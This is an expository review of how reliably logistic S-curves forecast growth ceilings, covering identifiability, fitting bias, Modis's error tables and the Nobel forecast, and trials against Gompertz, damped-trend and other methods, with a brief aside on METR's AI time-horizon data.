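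The growth rate still has the larger effect at the midpoint, but the ceiling's effect becomes larger between steps 7 and 8. Daly and colleagues (2018), whose analysis Sandberg and colleagues describe, found a similar shift around the midpoint of a logistic curve running from time 0 to time 30. Measurements up to time 10 were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and after time 20 the reverse was true.

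Later data are more useful for finding the ceiling. If a forecaster applies the three-point formula to steps 4, 5 and 6, which span the midpoint, a 2% error in the last value gives a ceiling between 897 and 1,143. That is a usable forecast, but by then half the growth has already happened.

A population that has finished growing presents the opposite problem. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) considers one that fluctuates randomly around its ceiling. An unordered list of its sizes, however long, determines the ceiling but contains no information about the growth rate. Estimating the growth rate requires the order of the observations, which shows how quickly the population returns to its ceiling after a disturbance.

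### When perfect data are not enough

So far the forecaster has known that the process is logistic. If that is in doubt, better measurements may not help. S-curves in general obey an equation of the form

dS/dt = a × H(S) × S

where H is the damping function. It starts at 1, when nothing hinders growth, and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic has H = 1 − S/M, which begins to fall as soon as there is any growth. Sandberg and colleagues compare this with

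H = min(1, 2 − 2S/M)

which means whichever is smaller, 1 or 2 − 2S/M. Below half the ceiling, the second number is above 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls steadily to 0. From there on, the equation is that of a logistic curve with twice the growth rate, so growth levels off quickly.

Suppose a quantity starts at 30.3 and doubles at every step until it reaches half its ceiling. Its path up to 500 is exactly the same whether the ceiling is 1,000, 10,000 or a million. A forecaster who had measured it without error at every instant until it reached 499 could not tell which of these ceilings was right or when the midpoint would come. The ceiling and midpoint are therefore unidentifiable in principle, however much early data is collected.

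The sudden change at the halfway point is artificial, and real damping probably sets in more smoothly. But a forecaster still couldn't detect smooth damping early if its first effects were smaller than the errors in the data. Bacteria that eat at full speed until the broth is nearly empty come close to the pattern of late, sudden damping, and a factory that can sell all it makes until it runs out of customers may too.

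Reaching the midpoint doesn't fully solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that are identical up to the midpoint and then differ because the damping strengthens at different rates. In the units of the worked series, all the curves follow the logistic up to 500. If the damping function then keeps falling at its old rate, the ceiling is 1,000. If it falls one and a half times, twice or three times as fast, the ceiling is 833, 750 or 667. A forecaster who doubles the midpoint value would be right only in the first case.

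### Two epidemics with the same beginning

These damping functions were chosen to make a point, but Sandberg and colleagues show that such differences can also arise by themselves. They use a computer simulation of a contagious disease in which individuals infect one another. Group A makes up 10% of the population and group B makes up 90%. The groups can differ in how many people are immune and in how long an infected person takes to become infectious.

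In one version, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune, leaving a quarter of the whole population susceptible, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after one day. In the other version, the immunity levels are different, and people in one of the groups take ten days to become infectious. The cumulative case counts match for 18 days and then diverge strongly. According to the paper, forecasts made before then "would — and should — have been identical." At least one would have failed, even though the forecaster had made no mistake with the data.

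The same thing can happen when people take up a new product. Marketing researchers commonly divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The curve's midpoint falls between the early and late majorities, but the first sales are all to innovators and early adopters. If those people buy for reasons that later buyers don't share, such as enjoying new gadgets whatever they cost, their purchases contain no information about how many others will follow. A survey of people who haven't bought the product could be more useful than another year of sales figures.

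### Knowledge from outside the series

If the early data don't determine the ceiling, the most valuable outside information is the ceiling itself. Suppose the forecaster knows that the worked series will stop at 1,000 and draws the logistic through the first and third values. With a 2% error in the third value, the midpoint then stays between steps 4.9 and 5.1, whereas it ranged from 4.1 to 7.1 when the ceiling was unknown. Forecasts of market share have a known ceiling of 100% if the newcomer does take the whole market.

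An upper bound on growth is less useful for forecasting than knowing the level at which growth will stop. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, but it may infect far fewer. If people mix at random, infections begin to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. That fraction is one half for an R0 of 2 and two thirds for an R0 of 3. But R0 is uncertain early in an outbreak, when a forecast is most useful. An unchecked epidemic also keeps infecting people after this point, so with an R0 of 2 it would eventually infect about 80% of the population rather than 50%.

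During the COVID-19 pandemic, the physicists Tátrai and Várallyay suggested that a logistic forecast becomes reliable once the total has passed a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues object that the ceiling used in this test may be badly wrong, as it was in that study. The rule is circular if the ceiling comes from the same fit. In the worked series, if the third value were 7% too low, the fit would give a ceiling of 286. The forecaster would think the total had reached 36% of the ceiling and that the forecast was reliable, when the total had actually reached 11%.

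Knowing the growth rate helps too, but less. If the forecaster knows that the ratio of filled to empty room doubles at each step, the first and third values are enough to calculate the ceiling. An error of up to 2% in the third value then gives a ceiling between 803 and 1,308, instead of between 582 and 3,595. However, the assumed rate has to be very accurate. Even with perfect data, a rate 3% too high gives a ceiling of 700, and one 3% too low gives 1,850. A biologist may be able to measure the growth of bacteria in fresh broth that precisely, but a forecaster probably could not estimate a new product's growth rate that precisely from the growth of earlier products.

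Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate helps to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve. They took five points before the midpoint of a curve whose ceiling was 1, added random errors and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They consider this a clear improvement, and the average did move closer to 1, but the estimates also became more scattered, with the standard deviation rising from 0.14 to 0.19. If these figures describe the spread of the 500 estimates, the typical error of a single estimate, combining bias and scatter, was about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. The method also assumed that all ceilings between 0 and 2 were equally likely. The true ceiling is the middle of that range, which probably made both averages more accurate than they would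 be in practice.

The forecaster may instead know that the curve is symmetric, so that the ceiling is twice the value at the midpoint, when growth is fastest. This helps only once growth has started to slow, and even then the midpoint is hard to date because growth changes little around its peak. In the worked series, placing the midpoint one step too early gives a ceiling of 667, and one step too late gives 1,333. The forecaster also needs a reason to believe the curve is symmetric other than the fact that the logistic is.

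*Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to identifiability in biology, recommends measuring additional quantities as well as using prior knowledge. For bacteria, one such quantity could be the food left in the broth. Laboratory scientists can also rerun the same process under different conditions, whereas a forecaster of world energy use has only one history to work with. Sandberg and colleagues report that Seagren, Kim and Smets needed several experiments to determine every parameter in a model of organisms in a bioreactor.

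A more detailed model does not overcome these limits. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) compares the logistic with two more elaborate growth models. Twenty-two observations from the first five days were enough to determine the logistic's growth rate, but not its ceiling or the additional parameters that the elaborate models use to describe the mechanism in more detail.

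### Whether the curve carries information about the future

Modis's argument for long-range forecasting requires that the visible part of a logistic curve contain information about the rest. In a strict sense it does, but only because the logistic formula ties the end of the curve to its beginning by assuming that the slight slowing at the start will continue in a straight line to the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing a formula with an identifiable ceiling, when the data themselves don't identify one, gives only "spurious certainty". The fit will produce a ceiling, and perhaps a narrow margin of error, but the margin is valid only if the formula is right.

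AI progress is a current example. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, counted in hours of work for a human expert. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic to METR's figures for 15 systems released up to November 2025 and compared it with METR's exponential. The logistic fitted the data more closely and put the midpoint in June 2025, though they acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and said they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released two months after that midpoint. Since a logistic reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, the ceiling must have been roughly four and a half hours at most. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated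 AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially by November 2026. These results don't rule out a ceiling. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four shapes, one of them with a ceiling, fitted the data about equally well and led to very different forecasts.

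Modis could answer that he doesn't choose the logistic for its fit. If theory establishes that a process is logistic, then straight-line damping is outside knowledge that he can legitimately use. But multiplication and competition don't imply straight-line damping, so the theory would have to establish it separately for each case. Even then, small errors would remain a problem. Modis allowed for an uncertainty of 10% in each figure when he defended his forecast of Nobel laureates. In the worked series, an error of 3% in a single figure was enough to remove the ceiling.

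*A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025), which uses logistic growth as an example, finds that allowing for uncertainty about a model's form gives more accurate parameter estimates and a better measure of the remaining uncertainty. With early data, that remaining uncertainty can be too large for a long-range forecast to be useful, as it was in the worked series, where both a logistic and a Gompertz curve fitted the early data.

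## Simulations of how wrong a fitted ceiling will be

Forecasters can't check a fitted ceiling until growth levels off, so researchers use simulations to estimate how far off it might be. They generate a logistic curve with a known ceiling, take points from its early part, add a random error to each point and fit a new logistic curve. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the fitted ceilings around the known one shows how wrong a forecaster should expect to be.

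### The Debecker-Modis study

Alain Debecker and Modis (1994) report about 35,000 fits of this kind in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They varied the coverage and the size of the error on each point. They also varied the number of points, according to extracts from Modis's 1992 book in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)*. Each fit minimized chi-square, the sum of squared distances after each distance is divided by the uncertainty of its point.

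The results are collected in look-up tables. A forecaster who knows the coverage and the error per point chooses a confidence level and reads off the uncertainty of the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. The confidence level is the share of cases in which the error should stay within the stated range. Modis complains that forecasters often leave it out. He says an error of ±10% is less impressive than it sounds, because it usually refers to a confidence level of 68%, so the forecast is that accurate less than seven times in ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range has to be about twice as wide to hold 95% of the time.

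Modis has given two confidence levels for the study's best-known result. According to the abstract, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. His 1992 book gives the same level, "nine times out of ten", but his 2007 essay gives 95% for the same ±20% range. The 90% figure is probably right, since it appears in both the study and the book. If so, the 95% range would be only slightly wider, at about ±24%, but a forecaster who relies on the essay would expect half as many errors above 20% as actually occur.

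In his energy paper, Modis uses the tables for three fits of his own.

| Series | Coverage | Ceiling | Midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking, running total | 30% | ±30% | ±1.5 years | 95% |
| World energy consumption, yearly | 70% | ±14% | ±3 years | 90% |
| US oil from conventional wells, running total | 85% | ±2.8% | ±3 months | 95% |

The uncertainty in a fitted ceiling depends on more than coverage. At 95% confidence, the range for world energy would be about ±17%, not much better than the rule of thumb gives at half coverage. Conventional oil has only slightly more coverage than world energy, but its range is ±2.8%. This is probably because yearly energy consumption fluctuates around its curve while a running total of oil hardly does, so Modis would have entered a smaller error per point for oil. He doesn't report those errors with the ranges, so the ranges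 are hard to check.

Debecker and Modis also examined how the errors in the three parameters are correlated. A fit that puts the growth rate too low tends to put the ceiling too high, as in the worked series. This is useful for what-if questions, such as how much the ceiling would rise if growth turned out a little slower. In the book, though, Modis reads the correlation as a fact about growth itself, that fast-growing things have smaller niches than slow-growing ones. The simulations can't support that, because they only show how errors are related when someone fits one curve many times.

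### What the error ranges assume

Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to simulated data that were themselves generated from logistic curves, so their tables show how wrong the ceiling will be if the process really is logistic. The deviations in the data were random. If they were also independent from point to point, as is usual in such simulations, the error in one value did not help predict the error in the next.

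Even under these conditions, the rule of thumb omits the number of points, which makes a large difference. Suppose the worked series runs from 3% of the ceiling at step 0 to 50% at step 5, and each value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10%. We can estimate the resulting error in the ceiling from how strongly each value depends on the three parameters. With twenty evenly spaced values, the fitted ceiling is within about 47% of the true one nine times out of ten. Bringing this down to 20% takes about 130 values. If 10% is the largest possible error instead of the standard deviation, twenty values give about ±27%. If the forecaster knows the growth rate, twenty values with the original 10% standard deviation give about ±21%.

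So the rule may hold for a long series of measurements, or for one with a long early stretch that establishes the growth rate. A forecast from twenty annual sales figures that begin at 3% of the ceiling will probably be less accurate.

Independence is a harder condition to meet, because a recession or a war affects several years in a row. If four fifths of each year's error carries over into the next, the average of 90 yearly values is only about as precise as the average of 10 independent ones. Modis mentions that one could see two or three smaller logistic curves within the history of world energy consumption. If so, the data stay on one side of the single curve he fits for decades at a time, and the 150 or so yearly values provide much less evidence than the same number of independent values would.

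Running totals make this worse. If a monthly production figure is too high, every later total includes the same error. The monthly record of American oil production goes back to 1920, so a running total has more than a thousand points, but each is almost the same as the one before. The points look smooth on a graph largely because they are running totals. If Modis treated the errors in these totals as independent, a range of ±2.8% for the ceiling, or ±3 months for the midpoint, is too narrow.

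Looking up the error range by coverage is also circular, like the rule that Tátrai and Várallyay proposed for epidemics, because the coverage is calculated from the fitted ceiling. Modis's essay applies the rule of thumb when the data cover about half of the fitted curve. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the coverage is overstated and the tables give too narrow a range. The further the fitted ceiling is below the true one, the less reliable that range is. If the true ceiling for world energy were twice the fitted one, the coverage would be 35% instead of 70%, and Modis would have looked up the wrong entry.

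### The low-ceiling bias

Modis warns in the same essay that fits tend to put the ceiling too low. He says the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, whatever program is used, and that errors in the data make this tendency stronger.

Discarding fits that have no ceiling can bias the estimates low, even though errors in the third value of the worked series led to larger misses on the high side. Suppose that value is wrong by each whole percentage from 5% too low to 5% too high. Of the eleven fits, five put the ceiling too low, one gets it right, two put it too high and three have no finite ceiling. A forecaster who wants an S-curve will throw away the last three, and the median of the remaining eight is about 660, when the true ceiling is 1,000. If the errors run to 10% in either direction, eight of the 21 fits have no ceiling and the median of the rest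 is about 410. Discarding failed fits is only one possible cause of the bias, but it shows how noisier data can make the bias stronger.

Marketing researchers have found the same bias in the Bass curve. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales that followed a Bass curve plus random noise, then fitted a Bass curve to them. Under conditions typical of marketing, the fit could put the number of eventual buyers 20% too low and the strength of imitation 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and how far sales were from the ceiling. The estimates also drifted systematically as observations were added. A forecaster who sees the estimated ceiling rise every year might therefore conclude that the market is expanding when only the amount of data has changed.

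*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that the downward bias can persist when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that individual estimates vary widely. Modis's fracking forecast also used data covering 30% of the curve.

Fitted logistic curves can also put the midpoint at the wrong date. Sandberg and colleagues fitted them to a simulated epidemic, updating the fit each day. Until the real midpoint arrived, at about day 20, the fits kept placing it close to the day of the forecast, so a forecaster relying on them would have kept predicting that the turning point was near. The researchers also note that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. This is the same mistake, because a logistic curve at its midpoint has reached half its ceiling.

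Their 500 simulated fits also underestimated the ceiling, averaging 0.88 for a true value of 1 when the growth rate was unknown. But the size of that error is hard to apply to other cases. The last of the five points was at only 27% of the ceiling, and each point had an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. That is about seven times the first true value, 0.007, and as large as the third. Only the last two points stood out clearly from the noise, so the range of ceilings assumed in advance strongly influenced the average.

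The bias isn't universal, although Modis says it appears "no matter what program one uses". In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020), Tátrai and Várallyay refitted COVID-19 outbreaks that had levelled off, using the first 10 days of data, then 11, and so on, and found an early region of "huge overestimation". One would expect this if a program reports an enormous ceiling where another would report none. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the bias can go either way when the data come from a different curve than the one fitted.

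### Correcting for the bias

Modis's remedy is to fit the same data several times with different weights on the points and keep the highest ceiling, "within reason". That ceiling usually comes from a fit that gives recent points extra weight. This makes some sense, because later values depend more on the ceiling than earlier ones do.

But it does undermine the confidence levels. A point's weight in the chi-square depends on its uncertainty, so giving recent points extra weight treats them as more precise than the forecaster believes they are. The tables also describe the error of a single fit, and the highest of several fits has a different distribution of errors. Suppose a forecaster could make three independent fits, each unbiased and with a 90% chance of falling within 20% of the true ceiling. The highest would be about 10% too high on average, and it would miss by more than 20% about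 14% of the time, nearly always by being too high.

Fits to the same data are far from independent, so the real shift would be smaller. It could also improve the forecast, since single fits tend to run low. The tables don't show whether the remedy corrects too little, too much or the right amount. Repeating Debecker and Modis's simulations with the selection step included could answer this, but someone would first have to turn "within reason" into a rule that a computer can follow. In his essay, Modis leaves it to the forecaster's "wise judgment". In his reply about the Nobel Prize, he nevertheless uses the 95% level from the tables for a forecast that he had already corrected in this way.

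Relying on recent points can also make a forecast less stable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French case counts from March 4 to March 20, 2020, which were fairly stable when the researchers dropped days from the start of the outbreak and much less stable when they dropped the most recent days. A forecast that already depends heavily on the last few values will depend on them even more after Modis's correction, and those are often the values that statisticians later revise.

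Wagenvoort corrects the fitted ceiling with a parametric bootstrap. Early data give nearly unbiased estimates of the growth rate and the amount of noise, even though the estimated ceiling is too low. The forecaster uses these estimates to generate many artificial series, fits each one and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall below the ceilings that generated them. Raising the original estimate accordingly should remove most of the bias. For electric cars and solar power, the corrected fits suggest sustained growth. Unlike Modis's remedy, this procedure follows fixed steps, so other people can test it. But it can't supply information that the data lack, and a corrected ceiling may be right on average but far off in any one case.

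Sandberg and colleagues suggest the more modest approach of treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. They think this is reasonable if the damping strengthens linearly or faster as growth proceeds. If the damping sets in strongly at the start, they would treat the estimate as an upper bound instead.

### Fitting the wrong curve

All the error ranges so far apply to forecasters who have chosen the right kind of curve. In *Technological forecasting* (1998), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested whether measures of fit could guide that choice. They simulated series from known growth models and checked whether the measures would identify the right model each time. The series didn't contain enough evidence for that. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam conclude that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

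The French case counts show why such measures are so weak. Every fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the data, including fits whose extrapolations differed widely. Almost any rising curve resembles a rising total, so R², the usual measure of fit, is close to its maximum even when the data don't yet constrain the ceiling.

The uncertainty is wider than the ±20% in the tables if the data fit a logistic and a Gompertz curve about equally well, because the two curves' ceilings can differ by 36% even just past the point of fastest growth. Modis believes that theory is enough to justify choosing the logistic, which is symmetric, but Wagenvoort finds that growth was systematically asymmetric across 120 historical technologies.

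A more flexible curve can allow for asymmetry, but in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, the estimates of a more complex model drifted more than those of the Bass curve as new data came in. Wagenvoort and his colleagues address this by using the histories of other technologies to narrow down the parameters. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), they report forecasts that are typically within a factor of two, even when made as early as 5% of the ceiling. That margin, from half the true value to double, is far wider than ±20%.

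### The Nobel forecast

Modis's forecast of American Nobel laureates is a rare case in which someone checked such an error range against later events. He fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative number of American laureates from 1901 to 1987. The fit was excellent, and the curve implied that Americans would win fewer prizes in future. *Statistical Framework* (2024), a paper on national shares of the prizes, reports that the curve predicted about 235 American prizes by the end of 2002, compared with an actual total of 270.

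Golden and Zantek (2004), in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*, refitted the curve with several numerical methods and different starting values to check that the solution was accurate. Modis again replied that a miss of 18% was within the expected error. The miss calculated from the 2002 numbers is somewhat smaller, at 13% of the actual total or 15% of the forecast.

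On its own terms, the reply is reasonable. If ±20% holds nine times out of ten and the errors follow a bell curve, a miss of 18% or more should happen about once in every seven forecasts, or once in thirteen with Modis's figure of 95%. By these figures, he was only moderately unlucky. One miss of this size neither discredits nor supports the error ranges. Testing them would require a long list of forecasts with their ranges and a count of how many outcomes fell within them. Modis had made well over 15,000 fits by then, so he was in a better position than anyone to publish such a count.

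His essay also gives examples of how hard it is to justify an uncertainty of 10% per point. When he updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, the old figures had changed by up to 80%. The Nobel counts don't have this problem, but the relevant uncertainty is how far they stray from the supposed natural law. No prizes were awarded in some years of the Second World War, and Modis counts this as a large fluctuation below the trend. The size of the error assigned to those years is a matter of choice.

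The comparison with ±20% is also too generous, because that range applies to the ceiling, which a curve may take many decades to approach. A forecast ten years ahead should be much more accurate. In Modis's energy forecasts, for example, the ceiling has an uncertainty of ±14%, but the range for 2030, thirteen years after his last data point, is only +4.2% to −5.7%. The proportions would be different for the Nobel curve, which had a different coverage. Still, if its ceiling was accurate to ±20%, a total that was 18% too low after a decade probably fell outside the range he should have given for that date.

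Using a running total also makes the error look smaller. Everyone knew how many prizes Americans had won by 1987, so nearly all of the shortfall of 35 arose over the next fifteen years, at more than two prizes a year. If the 1987 total had been 180, for example, the forecast would have allowed for 55 new prizes and Americans would have won 90, which is a large error for anyone who wanted to know about future prizes.

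Later events suggest that the problem was more than bad luck. *Statistical Framework* describes a later model, fitted to data up to 2009, in which the United States and the rest of the world compete for prizes and each can expect to win about half of future prizes. If that model is right, the American total has no ceiling as long as the prizes continue, so no error range around a fitted ceiling could have been wide enough.

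## Trials of logistic curves against other forecasting methods

The Nobel forecast is a single case, so it can't show whether logistic curves usually forecast better than other methods. To test this, researchers fit several methods to the early part of the same series, forecast the rest with each, and compare the errors. Most of these tests are hindcasts, in which the researcher already has the later values but leaves them out when fitting the models.

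The comparison with the Gompertz matters most, because Modis's law implies that the logistic should win it.

### Telephones

Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 growth-curve models on 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and scored its forecasts for the next 10 or 11 years. They measured the average error as a percentage of the true value and the root mean square error, which penalizes large misses more heavily.

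*Forecasting with growth curves* found that the simple logistic significantly outperformed models such as the extended logistic and FLOG, a more flexible version of the logistic, but the Gompertz was also in the leading group. Telephones should suit Modis's theory, since they spread through a limited population and become more useful as more people own them. If the logistic has no clear advantage over the Gompertz even for telephones, its success is probably due more to its simplicity than to a law.

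All 17 models were growth curves, so the trial doesn't show whether a method with no S-shape would have done better. Ten years is also short compared with the decades Marchetti and Modis have in mind. Meade (1984) had already reviewed the published applications of growth curves in *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* and doubted the value of long-term forecasts made from them.

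### Starting from the latest value

The third model in the leading group was the local logistic, which an earlier article with the same main title, *Forecasting with growth curves* (1988), developed. An ordinary logistic forecast is read off the fitted curve, even if the latest observation is some way from it. A local logistic starts from the latest observation S and forecasts the value h steps ahead as

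MS / (S + (M − S)exp(−ah))

Suppose a recession leaves the worked series at 600 in step 6 instead of the curve's 667. The ordinary logistic still forecasts 800 for step 7, which assumes that the series will return to the curve at once. The local logistic doubles the ratio of filled to empty room from 1.5 to 3 and forecasts 750. Modis's view that deviations disappear supports the ordinary version, while the logistic equation itself supports the local one. Both were in the leading group in the telephone trial, which therefore gives little reason to prefer either.

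The statistician Andrew Harvey proposed another way to do this in 1984. Along a logistic curve, growth divided by the square of the current size falls at a constant percentage rate. In the worked series it halves at every step. Taking logarithms gives

ln(dS/dt) = 2 ln S + constant − at

A forecaster can estimate this equation by ordinary regression without first choosing a ceiling. The equation forecasts the next increase, which the forecaster adds to the latest observed value.

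Harvey also estimated the coefficient on ln S from the data. A coefficient of 2 gives the logistic and 1 gives the Gompertz, so the estimate can show which curve fits better. Franses offers a different regression for this choice in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, and warns that using the wrong curve can substantially affect the forecast. In early data, S and time rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate with either regression.

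### The damped trend

The fairest rival to the logistic is a method that levels off without any theory of growth. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced one in 1985, the damped trend. It estimates the current level of a series and its current increase per period, giving recent data the most weight. It then assumes that each future increase will be a fixed fraction φ of the one before. If the level is L and the increase is b, the forecast h steps ahead is

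L + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With φ equal to 1, this is a straight line. With φ below 1, the forecast flattens and approaches L + bφ/(1 − φ).

At step 6 of the worked series, the level is 667 and the latest increase is 167. A damped trend with φ = 0.8 forecasts increases of 133, 107 and 85 over the next three steps and reaches 1,159 by step 12. The true value is 992, and a straight line would give 1,667. The damped trend does much worse before the midpoint because it can't represent accelerating growth. With the same φ, its forecasts from step 2 never rise above 320.

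Applying the method to the logarithm of the series solves this problem, because the forecast can then accelerate before it flattens. The result is a Gompertz curve, whose logarithm also rises by a constant fraction of its previous increase. From step 2, a φ of 0.8 gives a ceiling of about 1,400. The Gompertz curve that passed exactly through the first three values had a ceiling of about 300 million, because those values imply a φ of 0.96. With early data, the choice of φ can affect the forecast more than anything else in the method.

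Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on 1,001 series from Spyros Makridakis's first large forecasting competition. The damped trend was more accurate than methods that extend a straight line, especially at the longer horizons. In 2018, Makridakis and his colleagues ran a much larger competition, M4, with 100,000 series. Competitors had to forecast the 23,000 yearly series six years ahead. The measure was the average error as a percentage of the mean of the forecast and the true value.

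| Method | Average error on yearly series in M4 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 16.3% |
| Linear trend | 16.4% |
| Damped trend | 15.2% |
| Average of no-trend, linear and damped forecasts | 14.8% |
| Winning method | 13.2% |

In the M4 competition, damping removed about 7% of the linear trend's error. The series came from business, finance, economics and demography, and nobody had selected them for growing under competition in a limited niche. Levelling off can therefore improve a forecast even when no natural law is involved, and at least some of the logistic's success should be attributed to this. But the gain was modest, and six years is too short to show how much damping would help over several decades. The logistic was not one of the competition's standard benchmarks, so M4 offers no direct comparison with it.

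Averaging forecasts helped a little more than damping alone. Meade and Islam also studied combined forecasts in *Technological Forecasting*, where they sorted 29 models into three classes by when growth is fastest. In their simulations, the right class was easier to identify than the best model within it. A forecaster who can't tell a logistic from similar curves loses little accuracy by averaging their forecasts, but the average will still be wrong if every curve's ceiling is too low.

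### Straight lines and exponentials

*Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) compared the logistic, Gompertz, Bass and log-logistic curves on 25 series of technologies being replaced by newer ones. The Bass and logistic curves were consistently the best of the four, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three data points matched or outperformed them.

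MacRae also adjusted the 25 series to a common height and length and averaged them. The average forecast about as well as the two best curves. He then asked 250 British managers with forecasting experience to forecast 12 of the series by judgment. Their pooled forecasts were more accurate than any of the four curves when he gave them the data as a table, though they did worse with a graph. Since managers could beat the curves without a formula, the logistic curve's advantage over informed guesswork can't be large, at least for declining technologies.

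Exponential curves have also had mixed results. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* tests Moore's law and Kryder's law on 804 yearly observations of the performance of 25 technologies in six markets. The laws describe steady exponential improvement in computer chips and disk storage. Neither held for every technology even within a single market. These results concern performance, which can grow quite differently from the number of users.

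### A trial with 120 technologies

Wagenvoort and his colleagues ran a much longer trial. They collected 1,362 series and kept 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They hid the data from after each technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its ceiling, then forecast the rest. Only 68 had enough early data for a forecast at 5%.

They compared the logistic and the Gompertz with the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, the general growth equation with the exponent θ. They set θ to 2/3 instead of the logistic's 1, so growth is fastest at about 46% of the ceiling. The table gives the typical error as a factor, averaged over the part of the curve still to come. A factor of 2 means the forecast is double or half the true value.

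| Coverage when the forecast was made | Logistic | Gompertz | Bertalanffy-Richards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The logistic had the largest average error at every starting point. This does little to support the idea that it describes the law of growth and other curves merely approximate it. The gap is small at 5% coverage, where every curve did badly, and larger when more data is available. The factor of two reported in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* is somewhat low, since the best curve's average error at 5% coverage is about 2.5.

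The averages do not show that the logistic is less biased than the Gompertz in early forecasts. At 5% coverage, the typical logistic forecast was only 2% too low, while the typical Gompertz forecast was 47% too low. The Gompertz errors were smaller on average partly because this low bias offset random errors that would have made its forecasts too high. When technologies reached their ceilings, logistic forecasts made at 5% coverage were off by a factor of 2.6, and Gompertz forecasts by a factor of 3.2. Wagenvoort prefers the Bertalanffy-Richards curve because its errors are fairly small, its forecasts from early data have little bias, and its ranges need less correction.

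Wagenvoort chose that curve's θ using the full histories of the same 120 technologies, so the hindcasts were not completely blind. The Bass curve was clearly less accurate and usually too low, but he had not adjusted his starting assumptions to suit it, and he draws no strong conclusion about Bass models in general.

The preferred curve has also changed as the data grew. In a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, J. Doyne Farmer, one of Wagenvoort's co-authors, summarized an earlier collection of 47 technologies with a Gompertz curve. The later work finds the Gompertz strongly biased. It also explains that the Gompertz can look right because the average of technologies that grow at different rates and start at different times resembles a Gompertz curve, even when each one is logistic. Averages are therefore poor evidence of what law, if any, individual technologies follow. This trial is consistent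 with the argument in Tankwa's *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities.

### What outside knowledge added

Wagenvoort based each of these forecasts on the technology's early data and on assumptions about plausible ceilings and growth rates, which he checked against the whole collection. When he made the assumptions about ceilings and dates much vaguer, the errors grew, but the ranking of the logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy-Richards curves did not change. When he adjusted them to the stage a technology seemed to have reached, which an analyst might judge from the shape of the graph, the errors from 5% coverage fell substantially. Information from other technologies may therefore help a forecaster as much as a better formula.

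Wagenvoort also tested forecasts made with a known ceiling. He took each technology's ceiling from its full history, fitted the Bertalanffy-Richards curve to its early data, and forecast when the technology would reach 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of that ceiling.

| Data used | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% coverage (56 technologies) | 4.7 years late | 7.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Below 10% coverage (86 technologies) | 1.1 years late | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

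In all of these results, the median forecast date was too late, so technologies tended to grow faster than their early data suggested. In the main trial, growth rates estimated at 5% coverage were typically about 25% lower than those estimated from the full series, which may be part of the same problem. Knowing the ceiling prevents the worst errors, but the forecast dates still tend to be too late.

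The ranges around the dates were too narrow as well. With data up to 10% coverage, the 68% range for reaching half the ceiling contained the true date for only 33% of technologies. Wagenvoort raised the share to 55% by widening his ranges by an amount estimated from the main trial.

### Hindcasts of energy technologies

Wagenvoort then chose several energy technologies because he expected them to cause trouble. The results show different ways in which a forecast can fail.

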